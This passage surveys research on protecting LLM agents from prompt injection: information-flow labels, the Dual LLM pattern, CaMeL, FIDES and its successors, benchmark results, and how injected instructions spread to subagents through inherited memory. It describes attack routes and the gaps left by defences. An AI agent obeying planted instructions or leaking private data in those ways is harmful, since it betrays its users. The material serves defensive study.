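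Judging by the scores, the baseline was probably not conservative. A detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would have reached an F1 of 0.667. The baseline raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

The objection about memory is stronger. In theory, the loop labels stored data, but a real system has to save those labels with the data and restore them in the next session. Otherwise, it could reload a poisoned note with a trusted label.

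The objection also matters for permissive propagation, which does not assume that everything in the context influenced the output and so has to work out what did. This is difficult. NeuroTaint missed 10 of the 85 cases that it could detect only by similarity of meaning. An occasional miss may be acceptable in an audit, but an attacker can keep trying until a live check misses. NeuroTaint also runs too late to stop a leak, so it is more useful for finding out which source caused one.

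### Prototypes and their present state

Labels are useful only if tools and agents can exchange them. Microsoft's prototypes use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call tools offered by separate programs called servers. MCP messages have an optional field for extra information. A server can add labels there when it returns a result, and the agent's software can add them when it makes a call. Software that does not recognise the labels ignores them.

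A server can also publish a policy for each tool. In Microsoft's example, the policy for a tool that posts to a Teams channel allows a message if the context is trusted. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them are permitted to read the content. If some are not, the software asks the user and identifies those members.

Microsoft has brought these ideas into several products, all at an early stage:

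- **GitHub's MCP server** can label its results, but users have to turn this on. The label package on pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) leaves enforcement to a separate service. It is absent from the latest version of its module, though GitHub may have moved it rather than withdrawn it.
- **GitHub Copilot CLI**, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that tracks the context's label and enforces policies for selected GitHub tools. It does not cover every tool and does not support other servers.
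- **A gateway**, which Microsoft released as open source, sits between an agent and servers that supply no labels. Someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels through the tool, and choose a policy.
- **Agent Framework**, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, has included a version of FIDES since May 2026.

Microsoft's documentation marks the Agent Framework feature as experimental and available only in Python. Developers can prevent a tool from running in an untrusted context, or limit how confidential the context may be. When a call breaks a policy, the software can block it or ask the user. A trial mode tracks labels without blocking anything, so developers can see how often the policies would interrupt normal work.

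According to Microsoft's May announcement, the software treats output from unlabelled tools as trusted and public, but the documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. Treating the output as untrusted is safer against injection. Either way, the output counts as public, so private data from an unlabelled tool could pass a check meant to stop it from leaking.

According to Microsoft (2026), someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the toolkit's Python package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI, the public index from which developers install packages, on November 17, 2026. Both contained code that steals credentials, and neither is still on the index. Microsoft also took a repository offline as a precaution and has not confirmed when it will return. Labels do not protect against this kind of attack, because the method assumes that the agent's own software is trustworthy.

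A simpler design labels the tools instead of the data. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway that all of an agent's MCP calls pass through. Developers or administrators label each tool with the confidentiality, high or low, of what it reads from and what it writes to. The gateway tracks one confidentiality level for the whole session.

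SAMOS stops the GitHub attack earlier than Microsoft's version does. Once the agent has read a public issue, the session counts as public and the gateway blocks the agent from opening a private repository, so the private code never enters the context. This also prevents the agent from consulting private code to understand a public bug report, even if it would publish nothing.

Labelling whole tools is also a problem when one tool reads both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests splitting the tool in two or having it report each file's confidentiality. The thesis tests SAMOS only on the GitHub case, so its effect on ordinary work is unknown.

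### Asking a person

Microsoft's prototypes can all respond to a policy violation by asking the user to confirm the action. Many agents already ask for confirmation before every consequential action, but people who see constant requests may stop reading them, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. With labels, the software needs to ask only when a call fails the check, and the request can show where the untrusted data came from and who would gain access to the private data.

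Kolluri and colleagues measured how many requests this saves. For each run, they count v, the number of tool calls that break a policy and so need approval. An agent's approval load is the sum of v over all the tasks it completes. They also report TCR@k, the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with no human help.

Prudentia is an agent that takes the policies into account when it plans. The model in FIDES is not given the policies, so it may choose a plan that needs approval when another plan would not. Prudentia's model is given the labels and each tool's policy. Before it brings untrusted data into its context, it has to explain why the data is needed and list the calls it plans to make next.

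Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. Without an endorsement, an agent that read the email would need ten approvals, but one endorsement covers them all. However, if the user overlooks a malicious instruction in the email, Prudentia will treat that as trusted too. Prudentia has no equivalent for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and situation.

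Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, the shares of tasks completed without any approval were:

| Agent | TCR@0 |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

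Adding labels to the basic agent cut its approval load from 48.2 to 32.4 without reducing the number of tasks it completed. Prudentia needed fewer approvals than FIDES, by a larger margin with o4-mini than with o3-mini. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini, the basic agent's load was 2.9 times Prudentia's, which puts Prudentia at about 17, slightly below FIDES's 18.8.

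On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Depending on the model and website, attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. However, the legitimate tasks were very simple: commenting on a post or upvoting it, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text.

These experiments counted requests for approval, but no people took part. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve the calls needed for a legitimate task and reject those that came from an attack. In the June test of Antigravity, however, the user approved a harmful action that the agent had described as harmless. Kolluri and colleagues expect that requests based on labels, which an attacker cannot alter, would help people decide, but they left designing them to future work.

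## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

A label check can refuse a harmful tool call, but by then the attacker's text has already entered and tainted the context of the model that proposed the call. Several designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the part of an agent that decides which tool to call next. The agent can still fetch and use a web page, but the planner never reads it.

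### The Dual LLM pattern

Most of these designs build on a blog post. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into two language models and a piece of ordinary software:

- The privileged model is the planner. It takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it sees no untrusted content.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment.
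- The controller is ordinary code that runs the tools, calls both models and stores the results.

The planner handles untrusted content through variables, which are names for text that is kept out of its input. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and shows it to the user on the planner's command. An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it can't make the assistant delete anything, because the only model that read the email has no tools.

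The summary needs as much care as the email, since a manipulated model can repeat an attacker's instructions in its output. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before showing it to the planner.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. It also doesn't protect users who paste an attacker's text into their own requests, or who read a misleading summary and send the data themselves.

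### CaMeL: a program instead of a conversation

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a more basic flaw. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and email it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and anyone who can alter the notes can make it return a different one, so the assistant can follow the right plan and still send the document to an attacker.

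The Dual LLM pattern protects the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order. This attack changes the data flow, meaning the values that the tools receive. DeepMind's system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), tries to protect both. For Bob's document, its planner would write a program along these lines:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
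address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. **Planning.** The planner sees the user's request but none of the user's files. It writes the whole program in a restricted version of Python before any tool runs.
2. **Reading.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. Where the program needs a detail from the notes, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format such as an email address.
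3. **Tracking.** The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls this record a capability. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as no more trustworthy than the notes.
4. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call. The policy for sending email might allow a known address and ask the user about an unknown one.

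CaMeL labels each value separately, while the basic taint-tracking loop keeps one label for the whole conversation. In CaMeL, reading the notes therefore doesn't stop the agent from sending an unrelated email later in the program. An attacker who changes the document's name in the notes could still make the agent send Bob the wrong file, if the policy lets Bob read that file.

The design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the planner sees the user's request but not the tool results. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer may be enough to read those results.

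CaMeL's main weakness is that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison is nervous about leaving this to users, because he still hasn't fully mastered the permission settings of Amazon's cloud after two decades in application security. Overly cautious policies would also bring back confirmation fatigue. But he called it the first credible defence he had seen that did not just add more AI.

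CaMeL is also late to detect plans that break a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the planner omits the approval step, CaMeL runs the entire analysis, with all its model calls, and refuses only at the end. CaMeLoT translates the planner's program into a finite-state model and checks its possible paths before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner, which can then repair the program. It can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. Because it only approximates loops, it may reject some safe programs.

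### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before it sees any results. FIDES plans one step at a time and lets the planner see results that are safe to show. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label m of each part with the label ℓ of the planner's context. It replaces a part with a variable if

ℓ ⊔ m ≠ ℓ

that is, if adding the part would make the context's label more restrictive. In a list of emails, for example, the planner might see the authenticated addresses of the senders but only variable names for the subjects and bodies. The context stays trusted, and the planner still has something to work with.

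The planner can use a variable as an argument in a later call. FIDES then fills in the hidden text and that text's own label. This allows finer policies than the basic loop does. For example, a policy for sending messages can require that trusted text determined the recipient, yet accept a message body that summarises an untrusted web page.

Sometimes the planner needs information from a variable. It can inspect the variable, which copies the text into its context and changes the context's label accordingly. It can also send a question to a quarantined model, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable.

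The second route becomes more useful when the planner restricts the form of the answer, say to yes or no, or to one item from a list. Constrained decoding enforces the restriction by preventing the model from producing any output that doesn't fit. Even a completely compromised quarantined model can then return only one of the permitted answers. FIDES records the type of the answer in its label, and orders types by how much information they can carry:

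yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. A policy can therefore let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a consequential action while preventing untrusted free text from doing so.

A one-bit answer is too small to hold an attacker's instructions, but it can still cause harm. If the planner asks whether an invoice looks genuine and pays it when the answer is yes, the attacker only needs to control that answer. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so twenty yes-or-no questions can let through up to twenty bits.

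### One task under each planner

Costa and colleagues work through a task in which a user asks the agent to read the three latest emails, check whether any requests a meeting, and create a calendar event if so. Suppose one email asks for a meeting on Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie.

| Planner | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | Reads the emails and creates the event | It completes the task, but text in an email could have caused any of its later calls |
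| Planner with variables only | Receives names in place of the emails | It can't tell whether to create an event |
| Planner with variables and a quarantined model | Asks about the emails and receives the answer as another variable | It still can't tell, unless it inspects free text that an attacker may have written |
| FIDES with restricted answers | Asks a yes-or-no question and inspects only the answer | It completes the task, and the emails contribute one bit to its choice of action |

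FIDES needs five calls. It fetches the emails, has the quarantined model check whether they contain a meeting request, and inspects the answer. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details in the format the calendar tool expects, then passes them to the calendar in a variable without reading them.

This breaks the rule that only trusted text may lead to a consequential action, because the yes came from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues relax the rule here because a yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. The email's sender still controls whether an event appears and what it says, which is acceptable for a meeting request because the user has asked the agent to act on what other people write.

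The older designs can handle this task too. In the Dual LLM pattern, "yes" and "no" can serve as fixed categories, and a CaMeL program can include an "if" statement that creates the event only when the answer is "yes".

### Six patterns for restricting an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

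| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing that the model does, if the text is in a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | The answer about the attacker's own document |
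| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted text through variables, and a quarantined model reads it | The values of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values that the program processes |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context after the model has acted on it | The first action, if the text is in the user's request |

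The patterns overlap. CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute, which extends plan-then-execute with a full program and quarantined models. Map-reduce is a special case of the Dual LLM pattern. FIDES also uses variables from the Dual LLM pattern, but its planner chooses each step after seeing the trusted parts of earlier results.

Two of the catalogue's examples show how much these restrictions protect. If a user asks a plan-then-execute agent to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the message but not the recipient, because the planner took the address from the request. If a map-reduce agent looks for invoices to send to an accounting department, a malicious file can cause the agent to mark it as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same thing by submitting a fake invoice.

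Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs. Their ten case studies include a customer service chatbot, for which they suggest an action-selector, and an email and calendar assistant, which has to work with what other people write. For the assistant, they consider plan-then-execute, Dual LLM and code-then-execute.

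### How FIDES performed on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which Kolluri and colleagues later used for Prudentia. Debenedetti and others published the benchmark in 2024. Its four simulated environments contain 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or paying a bill. Each environment also has injection tasks, which are goals an attacker tries to achieve by planting instructions in the data the agent reads. A security test pairs a user task with an injection task and checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal, both or neither.

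Costa and colleagues published their results in 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both now old models. For the security tests they used GPT-4o and an attack that assumes knowledge of the agent's tools. The numbers of successful injections were:

| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 0 |
| Planner with variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

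Hiding text in variables greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, but FIDES stopped all of them only when it also used policy checks. Without the checks, its planner could inspect an untrusted variable and then continue as before. A much simpler defence, which asks the model at the start to discard any tools it won't need, let through 20 injections.

Costa and colleagues corrected these counts by hand. AgentDojo had counted 160 successes against the basic planner, 23 against FIDES without checks and 3 with them. The corrections removed cases in which a policy had blocked the call, actions that the policies allow (such as creating a calendar event with no other participants), and attacks that changed only the wording of a reply. The last group reflects a real limitation, because the policies do not cover what the agent tells its user. An attacker might still get the agent to recommend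 a particular attraction to a traveller.

Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive in a field marked as trusted. The zero result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but people deploying a real system would have to choose labels without knowing where attacks will come from. The tested version also left out constrained decoding, which most of the tasks did not need, so the test did not measure how well the one-bit limit works.

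Utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed, varied a great deal between environments. With policy checks on and no attacks, the results were:

| Environment | Basic planner, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic planner, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

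FIDES did better than the basic planner everywhere except travel. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, and these tasks leak none. The basic planner could therefore read reviews and act on them, while FIDES had to work through variables that GPT-4o often handled badly. With o1, the gap in travel shrank from 32 points to 7.

The paper reports that utility was lower with FIDES than with the basic planner, by 6.3 percentage points for o1 (from about 84% to 78%) and 23.7 points for GPT-4o (from about 84% to 61%). Both differences are averages over the four environments, with no attacks and no policy checks.

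Both figures leave out the checks that stop the attacks, so neither shows the full loss in performance from security. With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of about 50% of tasks with GPT-4o and 61% with o1, compared with about 84% for an unprotected basic planner on either model. The loss was therefore roughly 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. The better model reduced the loss considerably, but FIDES with o1 still completed over a quarter fewer tasks than the unprotected planner.

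Many of GPT-4o's failures were expected, since the policies are supposed to stop an agent from making a payment after it has read instructions in an untrusted file. In other cases, the model made mistakes. It confused variable names, and in one Slack task it fetched a list of channels that it didn't need, which made its context untrusted. It also sometimes succeeded by luck. When a user asked it to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious, it judged by the size of one payment and never looked at the untrusted descriptions, so its context stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change.

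### What these designs cost in 2026

Later studies have measured how much computation these designs need, mostly by comparing them with CaMeL. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. Such agents normally decide where to click after seeing the screen, which seems to make them a poor fit for CaMeL. The adapted planner therefore writes a program in advance that covers the screens likely to come up, with a fallback for each foreseeable problem. A quarantined model then examines the actual screen and returns the case that applies.

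These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and about half of each consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. CaMeL's AgentDojo programs averaged 52 lines and 5 tool calls. The CaMeL version still used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because it calls the planner once. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step.

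Performance fell sharply. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the CaMeL version completed 28.4% of 109 tasks on its first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts. Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts and assumes that someone can pick out the successful one.

They also left out CaMeL's policies. A policy can allow or block an email based on the recipient's address, but it can't do the same for a click at given coordinates without information about what is on the screen. As a result, an attacker could not add steps to the program but could influence which branch it took. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its program included a step for dismissing cookie notices. Extra checks that compared the screenshot with the page's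 code, or used a second model, did not reliably prevent such attacks.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps the ordinary agent loop to try to avoid most of CaMeL's overhead. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and the tool definitions, then lists what the agent may do, including where each sensitive argument must come from. Ordinary code compares every proposed call with the list. If a useful action is missing, another model decides whether to add it. On a subset of tests, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

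With the Qwen3-max model, ToolFence and CaMeL both reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero. Without attacks, ToolFence completed 64.3% of tasks, compared with 43.1% for CaMeL and 66.3% for the unprotected agent. But on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence and 35.2% against CaMeL. A perfect score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence of safety against other kinds of attack, even for designs with strong theoretical guarantees.

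CaMeL's planner also has to be good at writing programs. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of them small enough for local use. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. However, the final program failed to run in more than 15% of cases on eight of the models, and in 68% on the worst. CaMeL had the model repair failing programs up to ten times, which added to its token use. It used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the unprotected agent. When there were no attacks, it completed 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for the unprotected agent.

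In CapLite, their alternative, the planner lists every call that will change something, and it does so before the agent reads any results. The model does not have to write a program or a policy. Ordinary code then allows a listed call only if the user's request states each recipient, amount, object or destination exactly. The same rule applies to any web address the agent tries to read. None of the attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the unprotected agent.

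| Study | Measure | Cost relative to an unprotected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | Tokens, computer use | CaMeL 1.88×, FIDES 29.6× |
| Li and colleagues | Running time, subset of tests | CaMeL 12.95×, ToolFence 1.63× |
| Xu and colleagues | Tokens, AgentDojo, mostly small models | CaMeL 3.3×, CapLite 0.6× |

These figures for CaMeL vary too much to support a single estimate, partly because they measure different things. CapLite adds little overhead but limits what the agent can do. When there were no attacks, it completed 28.1% of tasks, less than half the unprotected agent's share. It can't repeat an action for each record it finds or choose between actions based on what it reads. On Gemma-4-12B, which wrote CaMeL programs reliably, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack and CapLite completed 42.0%.

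### When the content decides the next step

All these designs work best when the planner can settle on its actions without reading the data. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent and define it precisely. Let D be the possible states of the user's data, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would solve the task if the data were in state d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

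⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Emailing a summary of the latest messages to a named colleague passes this test because the agent takes the same steps whatever the messages say. The meeting task fails because the right action depends on whether someone asked for a meeting. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% for Slack and 44% for banking.

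The meeting task is still manageable because its two possible outcomes are known in advance. Planning becomes seriously difficult when the content itself specifies the actions. If a user asks an agent to complete everything due today on a to-do list, the planner can't write the steps without reading the list, which may contain an attacker's entry. Li and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a website emails a verification code with instructions to enter it on another page, so an agent that ignored every outside instruction could not log in.

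A planner has few options in such cases. It can have the quarantined model choose from a list of developer-approved actions, which works if the right action is on the list. FIDES can also inspect the content, but a person must then approve most consequential calls.

Researchers disagree about how often this problem arises. Foerster and colleagues argue that many tasks depend less on data than they appear to. A planner can predict that it may have to dismiss a cookie notice or retry a failed click without having seen the screen, and their results suggest that stronger planners predict such steps better. They accept that prediction doesn't help when the required actions appear only in untrusted data.

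Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, think that the usual benchmarks overstate the usefulness of defences that keep the agent from reading anything but the user's request. In most of the benchmark tasks, that request states everything the agent needs, so these defences lose little. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of task in which the agent has to act on what it finds, such as a configuration file. They tested eight defences, and none combined strong security and explainability with high utility and low delay. Some of the defences that restrict an agent's actions stopped the agent so early that it could not do complex tasks.

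## Choosing what a new subagent inherits

An agent that has read untrusted text can pass it on when it creates a subagent. Copying some or all of a parent agent's context into a new subagent is called context inheritance, and some products do it by default. A subagent may also receive its parent's standing instructions, tools, network access and credentials (the keys and logins that tools use to access the user's accounts).

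Developers have to decide separately which conversation history, tools and credentials a subagent inherits, because limiting one does not limit the others. A subagent that starts with an empty conversation but keeps all its parent's tools and credentials can still leak private data if it reads a malicious page.

### Three modes and two rules

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models what should happen when an agent creates a subagent. It treats the agents as a tree with the main agent at the root. Each subagent has one parent, a role such as planning or retrieval, and a memory mode that determines how much of its parent's memory it receives. Memory here includes the conversation, retrieved information, and notes the agent keeps between sessions.

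The model sets invariants, which are conditions that a correct system must never break. Under the memory invariant, a child may hold no more of its parent's memory than its mode allows. Let m(a) be the memory of parent a, m(b) the memory of its child b, and σ(a, b) the part of m(a) that the parent selects for the child.

| Mode | What the child receives | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All of the parent's memory | m(b) ⊆ m(a) |
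| Partial | A selected part of it | m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) |
| None | None of it | m(b) ⊆ ∅ |

Checking this condition catches software that copies more than the developer intended. It does not make full inheritance safe, because a system in full mode meets the condition even if the memory it copies contains an attacker's instructions.

The invariant for resources is that a subagent may use only what its role requires. If ρ(b) is the role of subagent b, and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of tools and services that the role may use, then

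Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

A subagent that summarises documents, for example, should not be able to run commands just because its parent can. Another invariant is that only a subagent's parent or the main agent can stop it.

### How one injection reaches every descendant

Suppose the main agent, a₀, reads a web page that contains a planted instruction, ε. The instruction is now in m(a₀). If the software copies memory in full, every child b that the main agent then creates has

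m(b) = m(a₀), and therefore ε ∈ m(b)

When that child creates its own subagents, they inherit the instruction too, so it spreads through the whole tree without further action by the attacker. If each agent creates three subagents and there are three levels of subagents, one web page ends up in 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 contexts besides the main agent's.

Cai, Zhang and Hei state this result for every descendant, but it applies only to those created after the planted instruction arrived, since earlier ones would not have inherited it. Inheriting the instruction also doesn't necessarily compromise a descendant, because models often ignore planted instructions, but each copy gives the instruction another chance to work.

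Full copying spreads private data in the same way. If the parent reads a confidential file and then creates a subagent to search the web, the subagent starts with the file's contents in its context. It then has all three properties in Willison's test, although its task needed only two.

With partial inheritance, the attacker's instruction reaches a child only if the parent includes it in the context it passes on. Passing on less therefore gives some protection, but this depends on the parent choosing well, and the parent may already be following the attacker's instructions.

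### Why cleaning the parent does not clean the child

A parent and child usually run at the same time, and most software does not keep their memories in step. The child works from a copy made at the moment of its creation, t₀:

m(b) = m(a) as it stood at t₀

If someone later finds the planted instruction and deletes it from the parent, the child still has its copy and may act on it. Likewise, if a user withdraws a request or adds a security rule, a running subagent will continue under the old instructions. Copying less reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because even a small selection can contain something that later turns out to be wrong.

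According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of November 2026, Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file. When it condenses the main conversation to save space, the subagents' transcripts don't change. Claude can also resume most finished subagents with their full history, including every earlier tool result. Text that has disappeared from the main conversation can therefore remain in use in a subagent's context. By default, Claude Code deletes these transcripts after 30 days.

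In Claude Code, a parent can send a running subagent a correction, which the subagent treats as part of its task. This helps if the parent has detected a problem, but the earlier text stays in the subagent's context alongside the correction.

### Tests on OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero

Cai, Zhang and Hei compared three open-source frameworks against their model. They focused mainly on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent that runs on the user's computer, and demonstrated four flaws in it using mostly default settings but with command-line access turned on. They then examined how far the same flaws apply to Hermes and Agent Zero.

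OpenClaw supports both subagents that hold a continuing conversation and subagents that do one job and return the result. Hermes and Agent Zero support only the second kind.

| Flaw | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| A child receives its parent's full memory | Yes, for subagents with a continuing conversation | No, a child starts from a prompt written for its role |
| The software does not limit tools by role | Yes | Yes, but harder to exploit |
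| Changes after creation do not reach other agents | Yes | Yes |
| A subagent can stop another subagent of the same parent | Yes | Not applicable, because the feature that allows it is absent |

To show that a new subagent gets a copy of the main agent's memory, the researchers gave OpenClaw's main agent a rule that applied whenever a message contained a certain word. They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history and did not mention the rule. The subagent still followed the rule when a message to it contained the word.

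The rule came directly from the researchers, so the test shows that a parent's instructions can govern an unrelated child, but not how often an instruction hidden in a web page would do the same.

The demonstration of stale memory used a shared file. The main agent and a subagent ended up with different views of the file, and the software alerted neither. No test deleted an instruction from a parent and checked whether a running child still followed it. The claim that the child would still follow it rests on the model, although it is hard to see how it could be false if the child has its own copy.

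Subagents in OpenClaw receive tools and login profiles as well as memory. By default, the framework withholds only four tools, all for managing sessions. The rest can include the command line, the file system and a web browser. OpenClaw also adds the parent's login profiles to the subagent's as a fallback, so the subagent can use accounts that nobody set up for it.

By default, four tools are withheld from subagents, including the one that creates new subagents. A planted instruction would therefore reach the main agent's subagents but spread no further, because they couldn't create subagents of their own. The most dramatic version of the result, in which the instruction keeps spreading, requires changing that default.

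The researchers repeated the tests with five other models: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five reproduced the core behaviour. However, these were single demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how often a flaw appeared.

Cai, Zhang and Hei conclude that the flaws lie in the frameworks and that changing the model would not help much. This is convincing for tool access, because the software either checks a call or doesn't. It is less certain for inherited instructions, because even when the framework passes a rule to the child, the model has some influence over whether the child obeys it.

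They are also cautious about the better results for Hermes and Agent Zero. Those frameworks copy less because of how their developers wrote the starting prompts. No policy enforces this, so a new feature could reintroduce the flaws. Hermes asks the user to confirm certain critical commands, which it recognises by keywords, but this leaves the user responsible for spotting an attack.

### No deliberate isolation of context

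*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), a second study of OpenClaw and similar agents, examines context sharing within a single agent. It compares agents with ordinary computers. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, and programs exchange data only through explicit channels. If one program in a chain reads a protected file, the next receives only what the first passes on.

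The researchers found no deliberate isolation of context in any of the four agents they examined: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a version designed for security; Nanobot, a version with very little code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container. Tools that run one after another share the same context, so the output of one can influence how the agent uses the next. Some separation may happen by accident when an agent condenses a long conversation.

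The effects were clearest between users. When Pirch and colleagues tested the four agents with an open Qwen model, all four let one user obtain data from another user's session in at least one of three attempts. The same attack failed against IronClaw when they repeated it with GPT-5.5 and a limited token budget.

NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses but still leaked data between users. A container controls what leaves the agent's environment, but not how the agent mixes data inside it.

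These tests did not cover creating subagents, and Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents such as Claude Code because vendors control those agents more tightly. Still, the proposed solution resembles partial inheritance. Each tool call would get a context with only the data it needs, and would have defined inputs and outputs. Each skill (a packaged set of instructions for a task) could run in a fresh context with few powers.

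### Four proposed remedies

Cai, Zhang and Hei propose a remedy for each part of the problem. To replace full copying, they would divide the parent's memory into segments and label each one by sensitivity, from public through task-local to privileged. A child would then receive only the segments that its role is cleared to see. If ℓ(s) is the label of segment s,

m(b) = { s ∈ m(a) : ℓ(s) ⊑ ρ(b) }

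In the joke-telling test, the rule would carry a task-local label that exceeds the subagent's clearance, so the software would leave it out.

This depends entirely on correct labels, and the researchers leave the labelling to future work. Even correct sensitivity labels address only confidentiality, while an injection violates integrity. A malicious web page labelled by sensitivity alone would count as public, so it could pass the filter for every role.

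For tools, they propose a fixed register. When an agent creates a subagent, the software records which tools the subagent's role permits, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. Ordinary code checks each call against the register, so later instructions cannot expand the subagent's permissions. The researchers state as a theorem, without proving it, that a subagent can then use only the tools listed in its entry. This holds only if every call passes through the check.

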